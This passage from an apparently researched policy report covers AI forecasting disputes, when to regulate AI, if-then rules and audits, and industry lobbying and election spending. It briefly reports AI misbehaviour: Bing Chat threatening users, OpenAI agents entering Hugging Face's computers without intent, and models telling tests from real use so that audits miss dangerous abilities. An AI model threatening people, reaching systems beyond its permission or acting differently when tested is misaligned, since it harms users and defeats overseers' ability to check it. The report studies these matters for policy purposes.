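Differing definitions explain much of this spread. The two Metaculus dates come from similar crowds, but they are four years apart because one question requires much more than the other, including a robot that can build things. Definitions also make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 hard to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer from Amodei's descriptions that such a system could do virtually all AI research without human help.

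But the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel really do disagree, and definitions can't explain why. The AI Futures Project's milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is at least as demanding as the panel's, AI that beats most professionals at desk jobs, yet the project expects its milestone about twenty years sooner. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, and most of a panel may take a while to agree that anything has happened.

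The panel's date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. The median panellist thought that 80% likely, so the chance of its arriving by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Alexander, Pinker and what a track record can show

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about the danger from AI. Pinker declined and instead published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) in the magazine Quillette on 26 September. He admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Decoder. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and badly constrained agents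 seriously, but he thinks stories about an AI sacrificing humanity to make paperclips confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

Alexander replied with his own open letter and used part of it to review Pinker's record. Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2023 he noted that models at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he argues that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just before AI reaches human ability.

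They also disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker argues that every intelligent system is better at some things than others, so it is a mistake to extend a single line from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander answers with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be bigger than a person because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores.

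That finding shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, but not that all abilities improve together by nature. Companies train each new model on more of everything, which would produce the same pattern. The finding also doesn't answer Pinker's other objection, that even a very intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Experiments take time, so his objection is a reason to expect slower change, but not to expect AI to stop short of human ability.

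Pinker's poor record on AI capabilities is a good reason to discount his doubts about capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their concern about existential risk, and every correlation was close to zero. The resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and similar indicators of progress. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI's effects on jobs, elections or human survival.

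Pinker replied again, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25 to 30%, and that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". ITHome gives Alexander's figure in June as 20%. Pinker is right that nobody can check this forecast, though a probability can be sensible without a record behind it. If humanity survives, a forecast of 25% scores 0.06 and a forecast of 1% scores almost zero, where lower is better, but humanity would survive three times in four even if 25% were the right probability. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Robbins points out that the two men agree on a lot, including that AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

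On the tournament's shorter-term questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and as individuals, neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, so it would be a poor guide to a sudden change. Taking the median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than relying on a typical member.

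The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, so the question will barely distinguish them.

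## Whether to regulate before the evidence is in

Lawmakers can't wait for every forecast about AI to be settled, so they have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

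*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI may be the clearest case of Collingridge's dilemma. It also describes a "pacing problem", in which laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 512-fold during a bill's three years in Congress.

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The first edition, as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned more bluntly that if governments wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make the harm impossible to reduce. Collingridge worried mainly that late control would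 be expensive, but the worry with AI is that it may be impossible.

### A simple rule for when to act

Four numbers show what the decision depends on:

- p is the chance that AI with a dangerous capability arrives soon.
- H is the harm it would do.
- r is the share of that harm that an early law would prevent and a later law would not.
- C is the cost of the early law.

Acting now is worthwhile if

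p × r × H > C

Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.3, H is $500 billion and C is $10 billion. The early law then prevents 0.1 × 0.3 × 500 = $15 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion, so the government should pass it. But modest changes to these numbers reverse the conclusion.

| Change | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $10 billion | Act now |
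| A later law would do nearly as well (r = 0.1) | $5 billion | $10 billion | Wait |
| The law costs twice as much (C = 20) | $15 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| The danger is half as likely (p = 0.05) | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | Wait |
| A later law would do nearly as well, but the harm is five times as large (r = 0.1, H = 2,500) | $25 billion | $10 billion | Act now |

Public argument is mostly about p and H, but r matters just as much. Two people can agree that AI is likely to become dangerous and still disagree about whether to legislate this year, because they estimate r differently. Someone who expects clear warnings and a quick response from Congress will put r close to zero, while someone who thinks nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is out will put r much higher.

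### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that an early law helps or, at worst, wastes money, but such a law could also increase the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two rival countries developing AI. The leading country caps the monthly risk its companies may take and makes them wait before a new model may help with research. Both restrictions lower the chance that its own companies cause a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late in the process, when an unrestrained rival can catch up. In such a case r is negative, and a larger H makes the law worse. Gan's figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates, so the model shows only that this can happen. But the waiting period resembles one that Amodei has proposed.

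The calculation also omits the value of learning. If an early law has an even chance of targeting the wrong danger, r falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the expected harm prevented drops to $7.5 billion. It would then be better to wait until lawmakers know which danger to target. But waiting doesn't always produce evidence. Suppose that a duty to report test results costs $1 billion and prevents no harm directly, but lets a later law prevent another 5% of the harm. The duty is then worth 0.1 × 0.05 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion. The value of learning is therefore a reason to delay strict rules and to introduce rules that produce information sooner.

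Laws are also hard to repeal. If the $10 billion cost is $2 billion a year for five years, and Congress never repeals the law, the total cost will exceed the $15 billion benefit after seven and a half years.

However, some options expire, and the rule accounts for this only if r is chosen carefully. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI when they want to. He lists 15 developments that would make it harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are some of the 15.

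| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Researchers find much cheaper ways to train models | Almost impossible |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Countries refuse international inspections | Yes |

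### The case for waiting

Sceptics of early regulation have good reason to distrust the rule above, because nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Insurers use past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can use theory to calculate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the frequency of small ones. Without past cases or theory, a forecaster can offer a personal judgement and point to a good track record.

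We have no past cases or theory from which to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster's track record doesn't help, because it can't show skill at judging very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it, but the second never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If they were compared by Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing that the first is better.

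Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject limits on AI development.

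One of their readers correctly replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claims that limits on development are unnecessary and that they would increase the risk. A government that waits because p is unknown is still acting as if p × r × H were smaller than C.

The essay also weakens the decision rule less than it first appears to. In the rule, p is the chance that a dangerous capability arrives, which is closer to the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can sensibly forecast. Their objection applies fully to H if H includes extinction. When H is enormous, the rule justifies almost any precaution, however small p is. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. A government can avoid this problem by checking whether a law would be worthwhile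 counting only large but ordinary harms, such as a week without hospital computers.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that a single probability misleads. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and treating the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might think that 25% of the weight is for catastrophe and 75% is against it, with nothing unknown. Another might think that 0.1% is for it, 0.3% is against it and 99.6% is unknown. Both would answer 25%, because in each case the evidence for catastrophe is a quarter of the total evidence.

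Those two experts should give a lawmaker different advice. If the second expert's view were about p, the evidence would rule out almost no value between 0.1% and 99.7%, and the expected harm prevented in the example could be anywhere from $0.15 billion to about $150 billion. With a range that wide, the decision rule can't determine whether a $10 billion law is worthwhile, but it does suggest that learning more would be very valuable.

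### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but they prefer resilience to restricting what companies can release. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a restriction "extraordinary" if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency order. The more of these features a restriction has, the stronger the justification it needs.

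People who favor waiting for evidence point to past overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

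Resilience against biological attacks would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. Resilience against cyberattacks would include rewarding people who report security flaws and helping hospitals and schools that can't defend themselves. These measures would also protect people from attackers who don't use AI, so they would have some value even if AI progress stopped.

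But resilience also requires acting before the evidence is in, since someone has to pay for DNA screening before the attack it is meant to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly, and that its record so far is "underwhelming". A plan that needs a competent government isn't obviously safer than a restriction that depends on a handful of companies. Resilience also protects better against people who misuse AI than against a system its developers can't control.

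Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument against restriction is that AI has no physical bottleneck. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Barnett disagrees, because training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make virtually all of the best ones.

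Each side is right about a different stage. Training a new frontier model is limited by the supply of chips, but an existing model can run on a few chips, and its files fit on a portable disk. A restriction might therefore stop companies from creating a dangerous model, but it would do little once copies were circulating. The limit on training may not last. Estimates of how fast researchers reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If training takes equally long, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the lower rate and less than one at the higher rate. Kapoor and Narayanan see such progress as a reason not to rely on restriction, while Barnett sees it as a reason to hurry.

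### Compliance costs and existing law

The cost of regulation is almost as uncertain as the danger. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites an estimate by the economist Will Rinehart that complying with existing AI rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. If the law in the earlier example had a benefit of $15 billion, it would be well worth adopting at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would cost far more than its benefit. Anyone who rejects estimates of the danger because they vary so much should be equally wary of the cost estimates, which vary 44-fold.

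Rinehart also calculated that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, just over half a working year for one employee. That much work is trivial for a company that trains frontier models but a serious expense for a start-up with five staff, so it is a better argument for exempting small firms than for having no rule. The magazine's other argument, that AI progress is slowing down, doesn't fit the measurements from 2026.

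Other critics doubt that new laws are needed. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They wrote in September, after Coxon's warning, and think mass panic is the worst setting for making sound policy. They also suspect that AI companies want permission to coordinate a slowdown because it would benefit them financially.

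Existing law has the great advantage of avoiding the pacing problem, since agencies and courts can apply the rules on fraud, negligence and competition to AI today, however fast it develops. But these rules mostly operate after someone has been harmed, and some of them fit AI badly. The main American hacking statute, for instance, is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Enforcement also depends on finding out what happened, which is difficult if companies don't have to report it.

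### The case for acting early

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, *Science*, May 2024) made an early version of the opposite argument, that governments should prepare before anyone knows how fast AI will advance. It proposed requirements that tighten automatically if AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Support for early action has since spread beyond computer science. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement from July 2026 (Görgen, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, 2026). The signatures show that the concern is respectable, but they don't make p easier to estimate.

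Barnett argues that a government that waits for a clear signal may learn where the point of no return was only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He recommends acting early with measures that keep later options open, such as tracking AI chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, protecting whistleblowers and possibly stationing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

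If the point of no return is invisible, this reasoning applies equally in any year and can justify any amount of precaution, so it is persuasive only for measures that impose little burden. Reporting probably qualifies. Some of Barnett's other proposals would be more burdensome, such as discouraging direct chip sales to small buyers and requiring chips that stop working unless they confirm their location. The full restraint he wants to keep possible would also limit AI research and require international inspections. It is therefore fair for Kapoor and Narayanan to challenge advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

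Gan shows how delay can reduce the value of a later agreement, even one that both countries want. In the model, the leading country starts six months ahead and both agree to pause. If the other country secretly resumes work at once, it needs 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years catching up would take less than six months. As that time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating eventually costs more than the pause is worth, after about 19 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The exact dates depend on invented inputs, but the general lesson is more robust and supports Barnett's view that cheap ways of checking on AI development have to exist before anyone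 needs them.

### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

Demands for more evidence are sometimes sincere and sometimes a tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, print three very similar-sounding statements with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess what each is about. A cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Members of Congress object in 2024 to a Californian AI bill. The physicist Fred Singer argues in 1990 that climate science is too uncertain to justify drastic action.

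The two requests for more evidence are less alike than they sound. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so asking for more can be reasonable in that dispute even if it was an evasion in the one over smoking.

Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument that the available evidence is biased. Companies hold most of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they can't observe a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Those successes didn't rule out a high risk,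 because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20.

Much the same applies to frontier AI in 2026. METR's report on Anthropic contains redactions, and the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed voluntarily. A lack of published evidence of danger is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues single out a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others that called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Five of them had ties to AI businesses that the article didn't disclose. The complaint about disclosure is justified, but the article's position is more moderate than the tobacco comparison implies. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and also called for incident reporting, monitoring and testing. The two groups have similar views on what to do first, since Casper and colleagues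 say that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce better evidence.

### Rules that need less agreement about speed

Rules differ in how likely the danger must be to justify them. Rearranging the decision rule gives the break-even probability, p = C ÷ (r × H). The values of r and C below are invented for illustration, and H is $500 billion throughout.

| Rule | r | C | Worthwhile if p is above |
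|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report capabilities and serious incidents | 0.02 | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Independent auditors test models and check safeguards | 0.1 | $2 billion | 4% |
| Government must license each frontier model | 0.3 | $10 billion | 6.7% |
| Long halt to frontier development | 0.6 | $200 billion | 67% |

Someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree on the first two rules but would disagree about at least one of the others. This pattern depends on costs rising faster than protection, which is plausible but not certain. A reporting duty would have an r of zero if nobody read the reports.

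**Reporting duties** are the easiest to justify, since they help both sides find out whether progress is fast or stalling. Companies write the reports themselves, which is the reason for **audits**. An auditor with access to internal models could check a claim such as Anthropic's that it hadn't yet doubled its rate of progress. But few people outside the companies have the skills to audit them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an audit can miss a dangerous ability.

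**If-then rules** go further. They are duties written in advance that take effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event. For example, once a model can complete a realistic attack on a defended network, a law might require its developer to protect the model's files against theft and limit who can use it. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped has little reason to oppose such a rule, because she expects the condition never to be met. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such commitments are voluntary.

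How good an if-then rule is depends on its trigger. Take the law from the first example, which costs $10 billion and prevents $15 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $5 billion. Now make it conditional. Suppose that watching for the trigger costs $1 billion, and that if no danger exists there is still a 20% chance of a false alarm, which sets off the full cost. False alarms then cost 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = $1.8 billion on average. If the trigger detects a real danger in time with probability d, the law prevents 15d of harm and costs another 0.1 × 10 × d, so

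net gain = 14d − 2.8 (in billions of dollars)

If the trigger works 80% of the time, the gain is $8.4 billion, much better than under the unconditional law. If it works 50% of the time, the gain is $4.2 billion, slightly worse. The two laws' gains are equal when the trigger works about 56% of the time.

The dispute about Anthropic's twofold threshold shows how a trigger can fail, because the company that the trigger would burden was also doing the measuring. Barnett adds that benchmark results are hard to translate into levels of risk. A trigger is likely to work better if outsiders can observe it, if an independent body decides when it has been met, and if it is set well below a dangerous level. A trigger based on an event, such as a break-in at another company, is much harder to dispute than one based on a rate of progress, but it takes effect only after some harm has happened.

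**Expiry dates**, or sunset clauses, limit the damage if a law turns out to be a mistake. If the law that costs $2 billion a year has a five-year expiry date, those costs stop after five years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date also forces lawmakers to look at new evidence at a fixed time. But a good law can lapse too, because Congress is deadlocked or because companies that oppose it only have to block its renewal. Expiry dates suit costly restrictions better than reporting duties, which become more valuable as the records get longer.

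None of these designs works without people to enforce it. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024 and found broad agreement that whether AI law stays useful depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. Hardly any of the experts came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies think. But the conclusion applies particularly well to if-then rules, which take effect only if somebody is watching for the trigger.

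### What both camps endorsed in 2025

The best evidence that people can agree on rules without agreeing on speed comes from Narayanan and Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team. After a workshop in July 2025 failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years, the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together to write a joint statement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, they endorsed these policies:

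- Governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and developers should publish detailed reasons for thinking their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate models regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal protection too.
- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
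- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress happening in secret, which could be catastrophic.

They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But for much more capable systems, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to keep working, while the *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

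The statement is impressive because Narayanan and Kapoor thought a rapid intelligence explosion unlikely and still wanted governments to look out for one. But it covers the minimum each side would accept, with no licensing system, limit on training or pause. That minimum was easier to agree on in 2025. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything were then between 2030 and 2035, and all five signatories thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

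If that forecast is right, reporting and audits are urgent but far from enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that self-improving AI will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do. The project has since proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would include a verified pause of about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to restrictions on that scale. But they share the project's complaint about federal inaction. In May 2026 they noted that the government had taken no concrete steps even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

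## How industry lobbying frames the debate

Much of the evidence about AI's speed and danger comes from companies that new rules would help or hurt. Some critics accuse these companies of exaggerating the danger of their models, which makes the models sound powerful, raises the companies' value and encourages rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Others accuse them of playing down the danger to delay or prevent regulation. A company could do both, by overstating a distant danger while hiding a present one.

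### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that regulation tends to drift towards what concentrated industry groups prefer, because they have more resources than the general public and care more about the outcome. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and hands the money to three companies. Each company gains $100 million a year, so it will pay lobbyists $2 million to defend the rule, while hardly anyone else will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $1.

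*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators can be captured without corruption, by learning about the technology from the people who build it and coming to see the problem as they do. AI regulation is especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

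A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of it, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. If the start-up closes, the large company may gain more than it spends on compliance. This only works if the rule covers start-ups, so the exemptions a company asks for are a good test of its motives.

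In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained too, because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and politicians could please both groups with one law.

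The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in a 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation protected them from competition. The model also fits his own side, where some people sincerely believe that light rules will bring faster medical progress or protect free speech, and investors in AI companies, including Andreessen, make money if the rules stay light. The model doesn't show whether the Baptists are right, since bootleggers would have profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm.

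Some kinds of evidence would help to separate the two charges.

| Evidence | Supports the exaggeration charge if | Supports the minimising charge if |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff privately think the danger is smaller than the company claims | Staff privately think it is larger |
| Outside tests | Models can do less than the company warned | Models can do more, or behave worse, than the company admitted |
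| Private requests | The company asks for costly rules that also bind small rivals | The company opposes rules that it supports in public |
| Behaviour when honesty is expensive | Warnings stop once they threaten profits | Disclosures come only after outsiders find the problem |

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending. The table shows this spending for 2026 in millions of dollars. The first-half figures, except Nvidia's, come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia's first-half figure is its total for the year so far minus its third-quarter spending. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), except Meta's, which comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs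 talk antitrust* (2026).

| Company | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 6.5 | |
| Microsoft | about 5 | |
| Nvidia | 3.9 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Meta | | 5.9 |

Meta spent slightly more on lobbying in the third quarter than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But the newer companies' spending is growing much faster. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in all of 2024 to about $6 million in 2025.

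*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. The companies' own filings total $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying statute. This difference makes it hard to compare the companies exactly, but it doesn't obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

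These sums are tiny for the companies. If Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, its lobbying cost about 13 cents per $1,000 of revenue. Headcounts better show how crowded the field has become. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. That count includes anyone who listed AI among the issues they worked on, so many probably spent little time on it.

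Lobbying filings don't support Brendan Steinhauser's claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which he made to POGO as head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action. Anthropic, which wants more regulation, spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, about 50% more than OpenAI. However, a company that favours regulation in general may still lobby against particular rules, and the filings list the subjects lobbyists discussed but not the positions they took.

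### Election money

Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its best-known donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, $20 million in February and had supplied half of the group's $80 million by the autumn campaign, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

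NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports the results, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at publication.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

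The share of Leading the Future's candidates who won is a poor measure of its influence, because many of them ran in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 winners, even if its money changes no votes.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though AI groups supporting him outspent those opposing him by almost two to one. Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but the victory cost it donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, later said he wouldn't give again.

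Both networks mostly avoided the general election. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to reporting by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Primaries have fewer voters, so advertising can do more to make a candidate known. Committees linked to Leading the Future did badly in the close contests they entered. They spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

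Public First had mixed results too. Several of the Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But it helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House. They wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

Campaign spending doesn't always win a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a strong reason to support regulation even when donors object.

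Opponents of regulation have a large advantage because stopping a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, must win over at least four Republicans. A group that wants no law has to persuade only 41 senators. The two networks spent similar amounts, but a dollar spent against a federal AI law may therefore have more effect than a dollar spent for one.

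Meta has concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through its own political committees to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry, beginning in Texas and Illinois. Because those committees belong to one company, their purpose is easier to trace than that of a network with many donors. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can pay for issue advertisements without naming who funded them.

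### What OpenAI has asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. A month later Time published documents, obtained from the European Commission, showing that OpenAI had taken a different position in Brussels in 2022, when it urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, a label that brings strict duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't apply the label to general-purpose models as such. OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked it for an overview of its approach to safety.

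This is some of the best public evidence for the minimising charge, because it shows a private request for lighter rules. Someone can consistently think that a future model with dangerous abilities needs a licence and that GPT-3 didn't. But it is convenient for a company to support strict rules for products it hasn't built yet while resisting rules for products it already sells.

On 9 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Its disclosed lobbying in the third quarter covered similar subjects. It talked to Congress, the White House and several departments about cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and ways to oversee safety. It also asked about antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI argued for the same rules in private that it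 supported in public.

In the same election cycle in which OpenAI asked for binding rules, Brockman was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted light ones. The donations were personal, not OpenAI's, and people inside a company can disagree. But both the donations and the company's request are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want from Congress.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

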